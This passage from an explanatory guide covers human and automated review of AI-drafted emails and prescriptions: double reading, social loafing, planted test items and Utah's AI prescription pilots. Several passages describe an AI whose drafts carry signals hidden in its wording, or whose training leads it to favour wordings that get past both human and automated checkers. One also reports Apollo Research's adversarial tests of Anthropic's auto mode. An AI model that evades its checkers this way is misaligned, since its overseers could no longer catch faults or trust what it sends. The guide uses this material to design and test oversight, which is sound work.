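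*Rewording by the reviewer* takes the choice of wording away from the AI. If the buyer writes "Please deliver the 40 filters on 12 May at €18 each, as offered", any signal in the AI's choice between "delivered on" and "delivery" disappears. The buyer is also less likely to include a renewal by accident, because they would have to write it themselves. But rewording takes time, loses much of the benefit of having a draft, and may introduce new mistakes. It also doesn't remove anything the AI conveys through the facts, because the reworded message still contains the delivery date that the AI chose.

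Rewording works only if the reviewer starts from scratch. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that in the Accenture experiment, the finished summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, although participants could use as little of it as they liked. A buyer who wants to remove the AI's wording should therefore write from the request and the list of approved facts, without looking at the draft.

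These restrictions suit routine messages best. If an AI writes 50 emails a week and 45 are ordinary orders, the organisation can put those 45 through a form with fixed fields. The reviewer then has five free-text messages to check clause by clause, and can spend much more time on each.

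## How much does a second check add, and how can a review step be tested?

A second check helps only with faults that the first one misses, so its value depends on how much the two checkers' errors differ. Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of bad messages. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both will miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. If they always miss the same messages, both will miss 30%.

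Real pairs usually fall somewhere in between, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the bad messages contain an easy fault, which each reader misses 10% of the time, and the other half contain a hard one, which each reader misses 50% of the time. Each reader still misses 30% overall. But even if they never confer, both miss 1% of the easy faults and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. If encoded content matches ordinary wording exactly, every reader is guessing, so adding more readers doesn't help.

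A second reader also adds false alarms if either reader can reject a message. Two independent readers who each reject 10% of good messages would reject 19% between them.

### Two readers in breast screening

Some of the best records of double reading come from breast screening, where many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screens in which the second radiologist did not know what the first had decided.

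| | First radiologist alone | Both radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for more tests | 2,928 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 698 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 2,842 |

The second radiologist found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%, and added 530 false alarms. Of the extra recalls, 13% turned out to be cancer, compared with 21% of the first radiologist's recalls. One would expect this lower rate if the first radiologist had already found the clearer cases.

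*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* gives enough detail to estimate how much readers' errors overlap. Its percentages imply 156 cancers among 28,636 women. Single reading missed 19 of them (12%) and double reading missed 8 (5%). If a second reader had missed 12% independently, the pair would have missed only about two. Both readers may have tended to miss the same cancers, or the consensus or arbitration used to settle disagreements may have overruled a reader who was right. That procedure probably also helped limit false alarms, since double reading recalled only 44 more women than single reading.

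The second reader can also be a program. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* describes a British trial that compared two human readers with one reader using detection software. The two arrangements found almost the same number of cancers, 7.06 and 7.02 per 1,000 women, but the reader with software recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for the two readers. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, notes that the trial's readers all had at least six years' experience, so the result may not apply to beginners.

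### Relaxing because someone else will check

A reviewer who knows that a colleague will read the draft next has less reason to read it closely. Psychologists call the loss of effort in shared work *social loafing*. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of it among people who approve AI drafts before a second check, but a mathematical model can show how much it could matter.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a checker who weighs the minutes spent reading against the cost of a missed fault. The chance of finding a fault within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. A checker who makes the best trade-off lets through faulty drafts at a rate of

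κ / (c − R),

where c is the number of minutes a missed fault costs later and R is the number it takes to repair a fault found in time. The formula applies when the AI's own error rate is higher than this. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so 0.85% of drafts go out with a fault.

Lijo's model has one checker but extends easily to two. Suppose a second check catches 70% of whatever the first checker lets through. A miss by the first checker now usually takes only ten minutes to repair, so the average time lost to a miss falls from 600 minutes to 187. Under the model's formula, the first checker then lets through 2.8% of drafts with a fault. The second check stops 70% of those, so 0.85% still go out, exactly as before. The second check therefore saves the first checker about six minutes per draft but doesn't make the recipients any safer.

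The cancellation is exact only if the first checker knows the second check's catch rate. If they overestimate it, more faults can get through than if they worked alone. Suppose one draft in ten is faulty and the first checker believes the second check catches 95% of faults. In the model, they then skip the reading altogether. If the true catch rate is 70%, 3% of drafts would go out with a fault. Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and professional pride or fear of blame could make them relax much less than the model predicts.

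The second checker can also be less careful because someone has already approved the draft. Lijo tested a related effect on an AI model that checked short company briefs against official filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment did not test people, but it is relevant where the second checker is an AI. Hiding the first checker's verdict from the second, as in the blinded mammogram readings, removes one reason to be less careful.

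### People and software checking the same commands

Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands also gives data on how much people's misses overlap with a program's. Anthropic reports that the program, auto mode, blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that it allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
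|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The people added six.

The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have blocked about 16 of those 116, so commands that were hard for the program seem to have been hard for people too. If all the commands were different, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and a few unusual ones could account for much of the pattern.

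People added so little mainly because their catch rate was low, not because of the overlap. Even 16 extra catches would have raised the total to only 90.5%. Reviewers with a 70% catch rate and independent errors would have stopped about 81 of the 116, raising the total to nearly 97%. A second check adds much only if the second checker is reasonably good as well as different from the first.

People could add more to an automated check of emails than they added to this check of commands. Auto mode mainly checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems, and the testers had to recognise such actions from the text of a command. With an email, a program would need the original request to detect that nobody had asked for "renewing quarterly". A person might also know something that is in neither the request nor the draft, such as that the company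 is about to close the building where the filters go.

A second check could add less if the message is meant to mislead both checkers. Suppose an extra term can be worded in 100 ways, of which the program misses 10, the reviewer misses 30, and both miss 3. If the AI picks wordings at random, 3% of the bad messages get past both checks. If it always uses one of those three wordings, all of the bad messages get past. The AI could settle on such a wording without any intent to deceive, since training that rewards approved drafts also rewards faults that reviewers overlook.

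An average measured on ordinary faults therefore can't be used to predict how well a pair of checkers would catch faults chosen by an attacker. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode on attacks designed to expose its weaknesses, and Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. No human results exist for the same attacks, so nobody knows how many of those still missed a person would have caught.

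### Testing with planted items

An organisation can test its reviewers by adding *planted items*, which are deliberately bad drafts, and counting how many they stop. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. For emails, the approval software has to hold back a planted draft even if the reviewer approves it.

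To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% of bad drafts, you need to plant at least 59 bad drafts and have the reviewer catch them all. If the trials are independent, a reviewer who misses 5% of bad drafts will catch all of *n* planted ones with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 drafts and 4.8% for 59.

Lijo gives the general formula and applies it to audits of an AI's drafts. After *k* checks with no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/*k*.

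| To show that the miss rate is below | Planted items needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Good reviewers will often fail such a test. Someone who misses only 2% of bad drafts has a 30% chance of catching all 59. If the organisation decides in advance to allow one miss, it needs 93 planted drafts to support the same claim.

Most human reviewers miss far more than 5%, so an estimate of their catch rate is usually more useful than a pass mark. If reviewers stop 70 of 100 planted drafts, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish them from reviewers who catch 14%, but not from reviewers who catch 75%.

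If all 59 drafts contain "renewing quarterly", they are not independent trials, because the reviewer will start looking for that phrase after the first few. The test will then show little about whether the reviewer catches anything else. Testing one person with 59 different drafts measures that person's performance rather than the department's. Anthropic's experiment had the opposite weakness, because testing each of 1,053 people with one command gives a good average but hardly any information about any individual.

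The planted faults also have to be as hard to catch as the real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of wrong prices and 40% of added terms. If 80% of the planted drafts contain wrong prices and 20% contain added terms, the measured catch rate is 84%. If the real faults occur in the opposite proportions, the true catch rate is 51%. Faults that earlier reviewers missed and customers later complained about are good models for planted drafts. It also helps to report the catch rate for each type of fault separately.

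It is harder to make faults as rare in a test as they are in ordinary work. People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so a test in which every tenth draft is bad will probably overestimate the catch rate. But a realistic test takes a long time. If a reviewer reads 50 drafts a day and one in every 500 is planted, seeing 59 planted drafts would take 590 working days, or more than two years. Ten reviewers could see that many between them in about three months, but the result would be the group's catch rate rather than any one reviewer's. If only one ordinary draft in 1,000 were bad, even this rate of planting would triple the number of bad drafts.

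The organisation can avoid part of this problem by keeping planted drafts in the queue permanently, rather than removing them once reviewers pass. Reviewers then continue to work under the conditions in which they were tested, so the result still applies.

Planting bad drafts measures only the catch rate. To find the false alarm rate, someone has to recheck a sample of the drafts that reviewers rejected, use it to estimate how many good drafts were rejected, and divide that by the number of good drafts the reviewers read.

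### What the error rates mean for 100,000 messages

Suppose a restricted AI writes 100,000 messages, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad, and the reviewer catches 70% of bad messages and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. The reviewer stops 70 of the 100 bad messages and approves the other 30. The reviewer also rejects 4,995 of the 99,900 good messages, for 5,065 rejections in all. Only 70 of these, or 1.4%, are correct.

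The review still reduces the share of bad messages, from 1 in 1,000 before review to about 1 in 3,200 among those approved. But whoever handles the rejected messages will find about 71 good ones for every bad one, and may start sending them out without checking them again.

A second reviewer with the same error rates can reduce misses or false alarms, depending on which messages they read. This assumes that the two reviewers' errors are independent.

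| Arrangement | Bad messages approved | Good messages rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 4,995 | 1.4% |
| A second reviewer reads what the first approved, and either can reject | 9 | 9,740 | 0.9% |
| A second reviewer reads what the first rejected, and both must reject | 51 | 250 | 16% |

When either reviewer can reject a message, the second has to read 94,935 messages to stop 21 more bad ones. At 30 seconds each, that is about 790 hours, or nearly 38 hours for each bad message stopped. This could be worthwhile for prescriptions but hardly for filter orders. Rereading only the rejected messages takes about 42 hours, but it releases 21 bad messages that the first reviewer had stopped. If the two reviewers always made the same mistakes, adding the second would change nothing, and the results in all three rows would be the same.

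### When a reviewer makes good work worse

These calculations assume that reviewers only approve or reject, but reviewers also edit, and an edit can make a good draft worse. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks, either alone or with one of 13 AI models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7.

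| Written and analytical tasks | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with an AI model, weak or strong | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to 6 |

People improved on the weaker models' work, but people who had the strongest models handed in much worse work than those models produced alone. Merali concludes that they made good work worse, bringing it closer to their own level. They had a financial incentive to do well, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay.

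The participants were doing a task with a chatbot, not approving a finished draft. Some may never have seen the answer the model gave when it received the whole task, and if so, they did not make it worse. The finding that a better model made no difference also rests on averages for only 13 models, so a moderate improvement could have gone undetected. The grades measured overall quality, so an editor who protected the client by removing a dangerous commitment from a report would still have lowered its grade if the editing made the report duller.

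Human changes can improve AI work. Kahn (2025) describes a medical study in which diagnoses were best when doctors gave a second opinion after ChatGPT. ChatGPT alone came second, and asking it for a second opinion on the doctor's diagnosis gave worse results.

For a short message, the safest edit is usually small. Deleting "renewing quarterly" is very unlikely to introduce a new mistake, but a buyer who retypes the whole order might write €81 instead of €18.

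### When review can be relaxed

If an AI makes few mistakes and reviewers add delays and errors of their own, an organisation may want to stop checking everything. Utah is trying this in stages with prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the plan for an AI from the company Nolla Health:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
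2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, counts the stages in prescriptions instead of patients and reports that the second stage ends at the 500th prescription. The one-year pilot runs until October 2027. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds the company to the safeguards in its proposal and requires all parties to sign any change to those safeguards.

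If the physicians found no errors in 100 prescriptions, we could be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. If they found none in 500, we could be 95% confident that it is below 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only 70%, finding none in 100 prescriptions rules out only error rates above about 4.2%.

Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, physicians would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions, and probably with at least one. A disagreement may not be an error, since two competent doctors may choose different creams. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may also just accept it, so agreement doesn't prove that a prescription is right.

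Review after the fact can limit the damage if a mistake is reversible, but it doesn't prevent the first mistake. A patient can stop using an unsuitable cream the next day. The pilot also limits how bad a mistake can be by covering only topical treatments, excluding severe acne, and letting the AI choose only from treatments approved in advance. An email that accepts an offer is harder to undo, because it may bind the buyer as soon as the supplier receives it.

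A weekly sample is a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and notice every error. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, they have an 18% chance of finding an error each week, and the average wait to find one is between five and six weeks. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the average wait is about 50 weeks, nearly the whole length of the pilot. A sample can reveal that an AI has become much worse, but it can't replace reviewing every output where a single bad one would be serious.

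Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, sets its review stages differently. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same numbers, but as total patients rather than requests per group. Counting by group is sounder, since a clean record with asthma medicines is little evidence of how the AI will handle diabetes medicines. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, reports that physicians review 5% to 10% of cases each month in the third stage.

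When Utah's medical board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended it by replying that a physician was still reviewing every refill in this first stage. How much that review protects patients depends on what share of unsafe refills the physicians catch. Doctronic reports 97% agreement between its AI and human doctors, but a physician who approved every refill without reading it would agree with the AI 100% of the time. Planting a few unsafe requests, such as a renewal for a patient whose other medicine makes it dangerous, would provide better evidence.

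An organisation that relaxes review also needs a rule for tightening it again. In auto mode, after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval if the agent can't make progress. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For purchasing emails, the buyer could return to full review after any serious error, and restart the count of clean drafts whenever the AI model changes, since 500 clean drafts from the old model are not evidence about the new one.
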